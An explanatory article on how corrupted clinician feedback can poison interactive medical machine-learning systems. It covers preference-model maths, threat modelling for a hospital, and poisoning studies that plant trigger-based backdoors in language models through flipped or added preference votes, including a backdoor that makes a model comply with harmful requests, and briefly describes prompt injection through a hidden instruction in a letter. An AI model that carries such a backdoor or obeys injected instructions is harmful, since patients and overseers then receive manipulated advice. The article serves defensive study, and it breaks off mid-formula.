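# Protecting interactive machine learning from corrupted human feedback, with medical examples

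## How a model learns from a clinician's input, and what corruption means

In interactive machine learning, the people who use a model repeatedly correct, label or rate its output, and the model changes in response. In most other machine learning, developers collect labelled examples once, train a model on them and then leave it unchanged. A radiologist who redraws the outline of a tumour, or a physician who marks an answer about a drug dose as unhelpful, is giving feedback, and later versions of the model apply that judgement to other patients. Feedback can be wrong, for reasons ranging from tiredness to sabotage, and the model will learn wrong answers as readily as right ones.

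### Why put a doctor in the loop

Holzinger (2016) made an early case for the medical use of this approach in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, though the phrase "doctor-into-the-loop" was already in use. He defined the approach as algorithms that interact with agents, including humans, and improve their learning through the interaction. He argued that automatic methods need large training sets, which don't exist for rare diseases such as CADASIL, an inherited cause of stroke that he put at 5 people in 100,000. A specialist can recognise a pattern from a handful of such cases, often without being able to state the rule behind the diagnosis, so a model that learns from her case-by-case answers might pick up knowledge that nobody could write down. Holzinger also argued that in some problems, such as protein folding or the grouping of high-dimensional genetic data, the number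 of candidate solutions grows exponentially, and a person who is good at spotting promising candidates can narrow the search.

He acknowledged that there was little evidence, and noted that experiments with people in the loop are hard to replicate because people, unlike datasets, can't be copied. *Interactive machine learning* (Holzinger, Plass and colleagues, 2019) later reported a benefit, but in a game. Players steered a snake across a map while software "ants" searched for the shortest tour. Each time a player crossed an ant, the program multiplied the strength of that ant's trail by five, whether the player's route was good or bad. One human tour had a significant effect on the shortest path that the ants found.

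Medical images test the claim about few examples more directly. In *CAIPI in Practice*, Slany, Ott and colleagues (2022) started a small network on 100 labelled CT scans. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm picked the unlabelled scan whose classification was least certain and displayed that classification with the image regions behind it. The user confirmed or corrected both, and the network was trained again. In the best-known configuration, which added one synthetic example per round, accuracy reached 97.48% on 6,000 test scans. The same network trained conventionally on 14,000 scans reached 94.67%. The task was easy, telling a chest from an abdomen, and correcting the explanations brought no clear gain over correcting labels alone. Still, the saving in labels is large. It also gives each wrong label more influence on the model, since one scan is 0.5% of a training set of 200 but only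 0.007% of one of 14,000.

### The loop, step by step

An invented hospital network can make the process concrete. It runs two systems: a chest X-ray reader that learns from radiologists' corrections, and a drug-advice assistant, built on a language model, that learns from clinicians' ratings. For the X-ray reader one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model gives an output. It outlines a shadow in the right lung and labels it pneumonia.
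2. A radiologist responds. She shrinks the outline, or changes the label to "normal".
3. The system stores her response, ideally with the image, the time, her identity and the version of the model that produced the output.
4. Developers, or a scheduled program, update the model on the stored responses.
5. The new model reads the next patient's X-ray.

A mistake at step 2 affects one patient, and a colleague may catch it. After step 4, it affects every patient whose film resembles that one. In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, Zhu (2026) separates these two uses of a correction, repairing the present case and changing the model. Zhu calls updates from a single, possibly erroneous response a structural hazard because their effects can spread beyond the region the clinician edited, and concludes that reversibility matters more than speed in such updates.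 *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2026) makes a related distinction between a physician who labels, corrects and steers the model to improve it and an AI system that merely advises a physician. Only the first arrangement exposes the model to the physician's errors.

Real systems differ in how directly clinicians' feedback leads to retraining. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe software installed at six Canadian institutions that runs imaging models inside the hospital and logs clinicians' responses to the results: agreement or disagreement, a corrected label, a reason for uncertainty, a flag for poor image quality, and the action taken next. The software also logs edits to an outline with the model's version, and developers can reuse these edits for retraining. *Towards Human-AI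 Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma* (2025) describes a breast-cancer pathology design in which the model's prediction becomes the final diagnosis if the user agrees, while disagreement leads to a new annotation and retraining. The developers of another platform, *MAIA* (2025), plan to let each corrected or approved prediction trigger retraining automatically. That would remove the pause between steps 3 and 4, which is the natural time to check the feedback.

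### What the feedback looks like

The hospital network collects feedback in four forms.

| Form | What the clinician does | What the system stores |
|---|---|---|
| Label | A radiologist records "no pneumonia" for a film | The image and the finding |
| Correction | A radiologist moves the edge of the model's outline | The image, the model's outline and hers |
| Rating | A ward doctor gives a drug answer a thumbs-down | The question, the answer and a negative mark |
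| Preference pair | A doctor reads two answers to one question and picks the better | The question, the preferred answer and the rejected one |

A correction carries the most information because it contains what the clinician believes is the right answer, while a rating carries very little. At the Montreal Heart Institute, Kadoury and colleagues counted 638 ratings over 13 weeks, of which 140 were negative. Clinicians gave their reasons on a fixed questionnaire. In 41 cases the model had missed a relevant finding and in 33 the clinician disputed a measurement, but 24 complaints were about unclear or wordy text and 14 were about slowness. Without the questionnaire, a training program that treated every thumbs-down as a medical error would have been wrong about the last two groups, which made up over a quarter of the negative ratings.

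The ratings also covered only 14.9% of the reports. Clinicians looked more often at cases that the system had flagged or that seemed discordant. Kadoury and colleagues point out that the clinicians' rate of agreement is therefore not an unbiased estimate of accuracy. A model trained on such ratings would learn only from the reports that clinicians chose to rate.

### From preferences to scores

Preference pairs are the usual raw material for language models, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. To train on them, a developer has to turn choices into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

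P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = s(A) − s(B).

This is the logistic function, usually written σ(d). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger difference moves it towards 1. The difference d is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only their difference has meaning. The scores also don't measure how much is at stake. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) notes that the model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. The difference is the same whether eight in ten doctors mildly prefer the tidier answer or eight in ten think the other answer would kill the patient.

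A reward model generalises these scores to answers nobody has compared. It is a network that takes in a question and an answer and returns one number. Training adjusts it to score preferred answers above rejected ones by minimising the average of −log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, in which each labeler ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, so one careless ranking could add 36 doubtful comparisons to the training data.

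Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for moving too far from the starting model. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers. Human votes affect the language model only through the reward model's scores, which can spread the effect of a false vote to questions on which nobody voted.

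Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best possible model under the RLHF objective implies a score for every answer. The score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing the answer to the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the question. Subtracting the scores of two answers to the same question cancels that term, so a developer can put the difference straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model on the pairs in one stage, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. DPO's match with RLHF depends on assumptions, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) concerns cases where those assumptions fail.

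Medical researchers already use DPO. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained two open models to sort patients' messages by urgency and by whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the triage that one physician had chosen, and the rejected answer was the one he had not. Llama3's F1-score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) for choosing the right responder was 0.55 before training, 0.58 after ordinary fine-tuning on the physician's choices and 0.74 after DPO. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, clinicians review sets of five candidate evaluations, which are then used in DPO training as chosen or rejected answers according to their scores. *Decoding large language models for radiology* describes a project in which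 GPT-4, rather than people, curated the pairs used to train a report-writing model not to invent earlier scans.

### Ten doctors and two answers

Suppose a ward doctor in the hospital network asks the drug-advice assistant when a patient with poor kidney function can restart metformin, a diabetes drug, after a scan with contrast dye. Answer A is to recheck the kidneys first, and answer B is to restart the same evening. Ten doctors compare the two, and eight choose A. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split exactly when A's score is higher than B's by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. Now suppose someone reverses some of the recorded votes for A, which is called a label flip.

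| Flipped votes | Recorded split, A to B | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 6 to 4 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 5 to 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | −0.41 |

Flipping three votes creates a tie, and flipping a fourth reverses the preference, because each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. With four flips, the corruption rate, ε, is 40% on this question. A real reward model would also learn from related questions about kidneys and metformin, which may weaken the effect or spread it.

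DPO and reward-model training both give more weight to votes that contradict the model's current ranking, because each pair's weight is proportional to σ(s(rejected) − s(preferred)). When the model scores A 1.39 above B, a vote for A has a weight of 0.2 and a vote for B a weight of 0.8. Eight votes for A then balance two for B, so the fit settles there. Rafailov and colleagues present this weighting as an advantage because it concentrates learning on the model's mistakes, and their experiments suggest that a version without it can degenerate. But a flipped vote gets the same extra weight as a vote that corrects a real mistake. If A is the right answer in this example, a flipped vote has four times the weight of an honest one.

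The two doctors who chose B before any tampering may have misread the question, or they may know something about this patient group that the other eight do not. Two doctors drawn at random from an 8-to-2 panel agree 64% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement of about 73% among labelers who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions. A split vote is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Feedback is corrupted only when it differs from what a careful, honest and competent person would have given, whatever the cause.

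### Four kinds of corruption

Different causes of corrupted feedback need different remedies. The most familiar cause is random error. A doctor at the end of a night shift might click the wrong answer, and her next mistake could just as easily be in the other direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates errors from fatigue or inattention by replacing a label with one drawn at random from the whole scale.

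Averaging works well against such slips. If each doctor independently picks the wrong one of two answers 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, a majority of five 5.8% and a majority of eleven about 1.2%. But averaging does not fully correct the scores themselves. If one recorded vote in ten flips at random, a true 80% preference for A appears on average as 74%, and the fitted difference in scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 however many doctors vote. The order of the two answers stays correct as long as fewer than half the votes flip.

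Systematic error shifts feedback in a consistent direction. If radiologists at one of the network's hospitals trained under a chief who drew generous outlines, a hundred of them will agree on an outline that is too large. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of feedback for language generation, notes that all annotators can agree on an item and still be wrong, because they share biases or because the instructions led them to judge a slightly different task. It also cites people's tendency to give learners far more praise than blame, which makes it hard to know how much of the 78.1% approval in Montreal reflects quality and how much reflects courtesy. Adding raters does not correct these errors, because it brings the average closer to the shared error and makes the result look more certain.

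Systematic error is common. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites a finding that annotators' preferences diverge for systematic reasons, rather than through random noise, in over 30% of examples. A single systematic error can do less damage than a single random one. The systematic error in *Beyond Binary Preferences* shifts each answer by one step on the scale, so a strong preference stays fairly strong, while a random replacement may bear no relation to the truth. But the shift does not average out over many answers. Systematic error can also go undetected in testing. In the triage study by Savage and colleagues, the physician whose choices trained the models also graded the test messages, so the models would have scored higher by learning any consistent quirk in his judgement.

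Self-interested answers come from people who know their honest answer but have a reason to give a different one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. It draws on earlier work on raters whose circumstances differ in ways the data do not record. Combining these raters' preferences into one score works like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative a voter ranks below it. Under that rule, a voter can gain by misreporting.

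A kidney clinic in the hospital network might want the assistant to refer more patients to it. Its doctors privately think that "adjust the dose on the ward" is nearly as good an answer as "refer to the clinic", but they rank the ward answer below a clearly poor third answer, which lowers its pooled score. They may sincerely believe that this helps patients. Averaging over the whole staff dilutes their votes only if others rate the same questions, and people with a stake in a question are more likely to rate it.

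In a targeted attack, someone corrupts feedback to change the model's behaviour on chosen cases while the rest stays normal. *Bridging the Gap* defines adversarial feedback as feedback that deliberately inverts a user's preferences or aims to mislead a model systematically. Suppose the drug-advice assistant trains on 10,000 preference pairs, of which 40 ask about metformin after contrast dye, and that these split 32 to 8 in favour of checking the kidneys. An attacker who flips 16 of the 32 turns the split into 16 to 24, the same reversal as in the table. Over the whole dataset ε is only 0.16%, so the assistant's average quality would hardly change, and the honest pairs about other drugs do little to protect the metformin answer. This arithmetic assumes that the other pairs have no effect on that answer. Experiments on actual models are covered under the question of how much false feedback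 it takes to change one.

Poisoning means any deliberate corruption, including targeted attacks and self-interested answers that the person knows to be false. Some mathematical treatments ignore the cause of corruption. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) lets a perturbation distort each comparison and assumes only that most perturbations are zero, whether the others come from bias, error or intent. Ignoring the cause makes it easier to design a training method, but it leaves out the fact that an attacker, unlike a tired doctor, chooses which questions to get wrong.

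### Prompt injection is a different problem

Prompt injection misleads a model while it is in use, without changing its parameters. For example, a referral letter might contain a hidden instruction to recommend a particular drug, which the assistant follows when it reads the letter. Once the letter is out of the conversation, the next patient gets the usual answer. Poisoned feedback changes the parameters, so its effect remains after the attacker's text is gone. Prompt injection can also lead to corrupted feedback if a hurried doctor approves the answer that the hidden instruction produced and the system stores her approval for the next update.

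## Working out who could corrupt the feedback

Each defence works against only some sources of corrupted feedback. Limiting how often one person can vote doesn't prevent a tired radiologist's mistakes, for example, and extra training for radiologists doesn't stop a dishonest supplier. Before choosing defences, a hospital can therefore write a threat model, which lists the people who could interfere with a system, what each of them can do and why they might do it. For a system that learns from feedback, four questions cover most of what the threat model needs to include.

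1. Who can submit feedback, or alter it afterwards?
2. What exactly does each person control: the answer, the case it concerns, the identity attached to it, or the stored record?
3. How many items can each person touch before the next update?
4. What would each person gain?

The answer to the third question is the attack budget, K, the largest number of feedback items that the hospital assumes an attacker can corrupt. What the attacker controls can matter more than K. For example, the drug-advice assistant's 40 preference pairs on metformin split 32 to 8 in favour of checking the kidneys first. A ward doctor who can only add votes needs 25 false ones to reverse that majority, making it 32 to 33, but someone who can flip stored votes needs to flip only 13, making it 19 to 21.

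An attacker's influence also depends on whether they can choose the cases they judge. The ward doctor writes her own questions. If she compares three pairs a shift and works four shifts a week, she judges 156 pairs a quarter, and she can use 25 of them to target metformin if the assistant keeps offering the same two answers. A contracted rater might judge 500 pairs in that time, but if the system assigns them at random from all 10,000, only about two will concern metformin. He could lower the assistant's general quality, since 500 pairs are 5% of the data, but he has little power over that one answer. The identity attached to each vote matters too, because 25 votes from one doctor look odd. If her colleagues leave their workstations logged in, she can spread the votes across several names and make them look like a consensus.

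### Who might do it, and why

Most of the people on such a list don't want to harm patients. Suppose the X-ray-reading model marks a faint shadow, a radiologist overrides it with "normal", and the patient returns a week later with pneumonia. If the hospital asks the radiologist to review the film for retraining, an honest correction puts her mistake on record, so she may be tempted to leave the label as it is. Her K is tiny, perhaps a few films a year. But her colleagues face the same temptation, and their errors would all be in the same direction, labelling films "normal" when the model had read them correctly and a radiologist had not.

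A radiologist's workload gives him more opportunities to corrupt the feedback. Each alert takes time to clear, so his days get shorter if dismissing borderline alerts teaches the model to raise fewer. He might dismiss hundreds in a quarter, and each dismissal would pass as a judgement call. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that even specialist radiologists disagree about well-defined tasks, so expert reviewers would struggle to detect tampering with borderline images. They were writing about altered images, but altered labels would be just as hard to spot.

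Money is the best-documented motive in medicine. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, also wrote about attacks on finished models, but the incentives they describe apply equally to feedback. American insurers rule on billions of claims, and providers want to maximise these claims while insurers want to minimise them. Finlayson and colleagues call medical fraud a $250 billion industry. They describe upcoding, which is billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant, and mention physicians who exaggerate anaesthesia times.

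Some billing practices can corrupt feedback without any false statement. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination, and to bill for component diseases such as hypertension instead. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but one diagnosis is missing. A model trained on those claims would learn that these patients don't have metabolic syndrome, even though nobody intended to corrupt the data.

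A hospital that uses billing codes as labels inherits any distortions the payment system has produced in them. *Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020* (2021), a review, includes the case of a nurse who coded a visit for a tetanus booster as back pain, which the patient denied having. *Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model* (2026) cites research showing that German newborn units manipulated birth weights around payment thresholds more after the country began paying hospitals by diagnosis group. Dowd (2025), in *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding*, quotes a RAND Corporation definition that covers such behaviour without alleging fraud: coding a patient as more complex than they would be coded if payment did not depend on complexity.

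Incentives don't always have this effect. *Economic incentives and diagnostic coding in a public health care system* (2016) examined Norwegian hospitals, where a 20-percentage-point change in the share of activity-based funding seems to have affected coding only marginally. The study pooled all hospitals and covered less than a third of treatment volume, so it could have missed local abuse. Still, a hospital that suspects a billing motive should check its own coding before assuming that the motive has distorted it.

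A person can also give false feedback to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a physician who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and enters particular codes or phrases in the record to get the prescription past an insurer's risk algorithm. Similarly, a ward doctor in the hospital network might vote against every answer that urges caution with opioids. She may know that the cautious answer is right for most patients but vote against it because she has seen a few left in pain.

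People outside the clinical staff have other kinds of access. A vendor that stores the feedback can alter or delete any of it, and may have a motive to, since clinicians' approval of the product may decide whether the hospital renews the contract. The hospital's database administrators have the same access. A contracted rater who is paid per item earns more by answering fast, so carelessness is more likely than sabotage, though a drug company could bribe the rater. If the network let patients rate the assistant through its website, anyone able to open ten accounts could vote ten times.

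A partner hospital in a shared project may have the widest control. In federated learning, hospitals train a common model without pooling their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. Someone who takes over one hospital's systems controls its cases, answers and identities, and could also bypass the feedback and write the parameter changes directly.

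### Eight scenarios

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) carried out this kind of analysis for health care as a whole in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*. They drew on 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025 to build eight attack scenarios, ranging from a poisoned pneumonia detector to a manipulated organ allocation system. Their usual attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator, who can add or change data as part of the job but cannot alter the model's code or the system that trains it. The motives they consider include personal gain, sabotage of a rival health system and hostility towards a particular group of patients.

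In one scenario, which closely resembles the drug-advice assistant, a hospital uses RLHF with 1,000 to 5,000 clinical examples to adapt a clinical language model to local practice. An insider with access to the feedback collection system secretly adds 100 to 200 biased examples. The model learns to recommend particular drugs whenever a patient's description contains certain subtle cues. Each recommendation is clinically plausible, so a colleague who noticed one would probably attribute it to ordinary variation between doctors. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would take 6 to 12 months.

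Abtahi and colleagues' figures imply a corruption rate anywhere from 2% to 20%. Counting examples per account would expose an insider who supplied 20% of the training data, unless they could use other people's accounts, but it would reveal much less at 2%. Abtahi and colleagues think even 2% could be enough, because they accept a claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples suffice regardless of the dataset's size.

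In another scenario, an attacker targets a program that schedules operating rooms. The program uses reinforcement learning, trying out schedules and adjusting to the feedback on them. The attacker submits false feedback that makes schedules favouring certain surgeons or facilities look successful, and the program learns to prefer them. A surgeon's office might, for instance, report that every list with its own surgeon in the first slot ran smoothly. Because the program has to balance efficiency, fairness and patients' outcomes, favouring one surgeon can look like a legitimate gain in efficiency. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that it would take 3 to 6 months for anyone to notice.

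The scheduling attack is more believable because it pays the attacker directly and resembles existing billing behaviour. It should also be easier to catch, because operating-room logs show when each operation began and ended, and false reports about delays would contradict them. No such log exists for a doctor's opinion about which of two drug answers is better.

All eight scenarios are projections. Abtahi and colleagues did not attack a working clinical system, the experiments they rely on took place in laboratories, and their detection times are estimates based on expert judgement. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios, meaning that studies in related fields support them, and low for the other three. Their proposed defence, which compares several different models and flags disagreement, is also untested.

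### Privacy rules and the search for a pattern

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy law can protect an attacker. In their main example, an attacker recruits 200 to 500 people to book appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted medical histories, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. An AI scribe, software that writes up consultations, records these histories accurately, and the hospital later trains other models on the records.

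Each visit looks genuine, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues write that most institutions avoid searching identifiable records on that scale because they fear breaching HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and that GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, creates similar difficulties. A hospital may also have to justify the search with evidence of wrongdoing that only the search could supply.

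Abtahi and colleagues' own reading of the law weakens this argument. They say that HIPAA and GDPR both permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and they concede that the difficulties are "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to set up a formal monitoring protocol, document its reasons and avoid singling out groups of patients unlawfully. The scheme is also weak because several hundred paid accomplices would have to keep quiet for a year or more.

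Privacy is less of an obstacle to checking clinicians' feedback. The network can remove patients' names and then compare doctors' votes about metformin on the same questions to find a doctor who votes strangely. Doctors have privacy rights too, but the network employs them and can tell them in advance that it checks ratings. Privacy is a bigger obstacle in federated projects, because hospitals choose that design so that they don't see one another's data.

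### Has anyone done it?

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone deliberately poisoning the feedback of an AI system in clinical use. Karolinska Institutet (2026), the Swedish medical university where Abtahi works, describes the scripted-patient scheme as hypothetical threat modelling.

The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone has been looking. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, did not expand its problem-reporting network to capture AI errors specifically until August 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, ECRI surveyed 124 leaders in quality, safety, risk and compliance, and nearly a third had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. To find out whether false feedback caused a wrong output, a hospital would have to trace what the model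 had learned from.

Outside medicine, people attack feedback that is open to the public. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to train the filter to let such messages through. The account also describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings to push CNN's app down the app-store rankings. A hospital is less exposed, because a spammer can open accounts in bulk while a ward doctor normally has one login in her own name. But the spammers needed no special access, since every Gmail user could report messages as "not spam".

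### A threat table for the hospital network

Suppose the network updates both models every quarter, using 20,000 reviewed films for the X-ray reader and 10,000 preference pairs for the drug-advice assistant. The network trains the X-ray reader jointly with a partner hospital, takes some labels from billing codes, and accepts a few ratings from patients. The budgets for the ward doctor and the contracted rater come from the arithmetic above. The others are invented, and a real hospital would replace them with counts from its own logs.

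The vendor has the largest budget but would lose its contract if anyone caught it. The overworked radiologist probably deserves attention first, because he has a motive every working day and could defend each false label as an honest opinion.

| System | Who | What they control | K per quarter | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Radiologist who missed a finding | Label and outline on her own films | 1 to 3 | No record of the mistake |
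| X-ray reader | Radiologist with a long list | Labels on the alerts he clears | 300 | Fewer alerts |
| X-ray reader | Billing staff | Diagnosis codes used as labels | 400 | Higher payments |
| X-ray reader | Attacker inside the partner hospital | Cases, answers, identities and parameter changes | 2,000, the hospital's whole share | Sabotage or advantage for a rival |
| Drug-advice assistant | Ward doctor who favours a drug or clinic | Question and answer, plus colleagues' identities if they stay logged in | 156 under her own name | More prescriptions or referrals |
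| Drug-advice assistant | Contracted rater | Answers to randomly assigned pairs | 500, about two of them on metformin | More pay per hour, or a bribe |
| Drug-advice assistant | Vendor's staff | Every stored record | 10,000 | Better approval figures at contract renewal |
| Drug-advice assistant | Patient or outside user | Question, answer and number of accounts | 50, if the website limits new accounts | Easier access to a drug, or promotion of a product |

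## How much false feedback it takes to change a model

The budgets in the hospital network's threat table run from a single film to 10,000 preference pairs. The danger of each depends on how much corrupted data a model can take in before its behaviour changes. Researchers measure this by corrupting part of a training set, training a model on it and comparing that model with one trained on clean data.

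Most of these experiments plant a backdoor, a kind of targeted attack that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen word or phrase, called the trigger. For the drug-advice assistant, the trigger could be the name of a drug.

Early attacks on human feedback worked by corrupting the reward model. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RankPoison, an attack first circulated in 2023. The attacker is an annotator who reverses selected rankings of candidate answers. In the paper, this made a language model write longer answers, which take more computation, without harming its safety training. In a second version, the answers grew longer only when the question contained a trigger word.

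Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried a more dangerous attack. They poisoned the preference data used to train a reward model so that a trigger word would make the final language model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They found this much harder than planting a narrow backdoor. In RLHF, the effect of a false preference has to last through two rounds of training, first the reward model's and then the language model's.

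### Poisoning a few percent of the preference pairs

Under DPO, a false preference affects the language model directly. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to run identical attacks on 21 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The version published at the ICML conference in 2025 covers 22 models.

One attack changed 3% of the answer pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an assistant. It rewrote the preferred answers in those pairs to mention a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or Trump, and added a trigger phrase to the questions. When the trigger was present, the poisoned version of Yi-1.5-9b mentioned the chosen name or topic 0.7 percentage points more often than a clean version, averaged over four names and topics. For Qwen-1.5-14b, the average increase was 82 points. Results also varied widely within a model. Llama-3-8b mentioned Trump 86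 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often.

Their other attack is closer to what a dishonest rater could do. Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, another public dataset, or about 3,100 pairs, and again added a trigger. When the trigger appeared, an automatic scoring model rated the poisoned models' answers 21% to 58% less helpful than those of clean models. Truthfulness scores fell by 2% to 20%, and honesty scores by less than 12%. Without the trigger, scores usually changed by less than 2%. The contracted rater could also corrupt 5% of the hospital's data, but he is a smaller threat because he can't add a trigger to the questions.

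Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions rose unevenly from 8 points for the smallest model to 78 for the largest. In the Yi-1.5 family, it fell from 2.3 points to 0.7 as model size increased.

To see how the effect depends on the amount of poison, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of HH-RLHF from 0.01% to 5%. They report a log-linear relationship, in which the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a straight line with the poisoned share. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, the fitted equation is

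log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the poisoned share, both written as fractions. If the logarithm is natural, each extra percentage point of poisoned pairs multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation gives 0.06% with no poison, 4.5% when r is 3% and 79% when r is 5%.

According to the equation Fu and colleagues fitted for Llama-3-8b, poisoning 0.1% of the pairs would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially. The fits are also too rough for a hospital to work out a safe corruption rate from them. The one for Qwen-1.5-14b predicts mentions of Tesla in about 6.5% of answers when 3% of the pairs are poisoned, whereas the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points.

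The damage can also spread beyond the cases the attacker chose. In another test, the trigger was a line giving the current year as 2024 or 2025. The attacker poisoned 3% of the training pairs, half with each year. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the two poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which were not in the training data. False votes about two blood thinners might likewise change the assistant's answers about a third.

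### One user with a thumbs-up button

An attacker in *PoisonBench* can edit the training data. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) studied an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. Such a user can prompt the model to produce a false statement some of the time and give that statement a thumbs-up whenever it appears. The researchers then updated the model on the ratings and tested whether it favoured the false statement in conversations without the misleading prompt.

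They trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks on single answers rather than from preference pairs. Their first false fact was about an invented jungle animal called a wag. Of 2,000 training items, 200 came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback.

The test compared the probabilities the model gave to two statements about the animal, one false and one acceptable. Before the attack, the model gave the false statement the higher probability about 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question that later users would ask. The figure reached 97% when the attacker had direct access to the training data and could write the answers too. Hilel and colleagues give the starting figure as 5% in one place and 0.05%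 in another, but the increase is large either way.

They also tried four false financial headlines, including one about a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in a single day. This time they varied both the number of false ratings and the number of ordinary ones, and trained 240 models for each combination. Part of the resulting grid looks like this:

| Ordinary ratings | Model favours the false headline, no false ratings | Model favours it, 1,000 false ratings |
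|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% |

The model favoured the false headlines over a quarter of the time even without an attack, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model. With as few as 250 false ratings, the attack's success rate could reach about 75%.

A third experiment rewarded code that skipped a security check. When 40% of 5,000 training items were false, the model preferred the insecure code 53% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% before. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed around 60%, close to where it began. A hospital that checked its assistant only with a general medical exam could miss this kind of change.

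The main weakness of these results is the forced choice. A model that has no preference between two statements will pick the false one half the time, so 51% means that the model had lost its preference for the truth, not that half of all users would read about wags. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) shows how much a model's ranking of two given answers can differ from what it writes. There, 10% of the DPO pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI. After training, a Pythia model ranked the attacker's answer first in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%, and a Qwen model did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. But the attack had only limited success on new questions. One possible reason is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, so a false answer can become more likely than the true one while the model remains unlikely to write it.

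Changing the training method doesn't seem to remove the effect. The 2026 workshop version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports it under both DPO and KTO. Longer training on the same data doesn't necessarily remove the effect of poisoned feedback either. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested an attack on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. With 8% of the training pairs poisoned, the attack remained effective through five passes over the data.

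### How many false items are enough in theory

Experiments can only cover particular attacks, so two groups have looked for general limits. Both assume a model far simpler than a real language model, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and its score is a weighted sum of them.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds new pairs to an honest dataset. The attacker wants the trained model to match a complete target, meaning a chosen set of behaviour on every question, and knows everything about the training. Honest pairs push the model away from the target, and each false pair can push back only so far. For RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting model, the number of false pairs that suffices is

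|w · G| / 0.28, rounded up.

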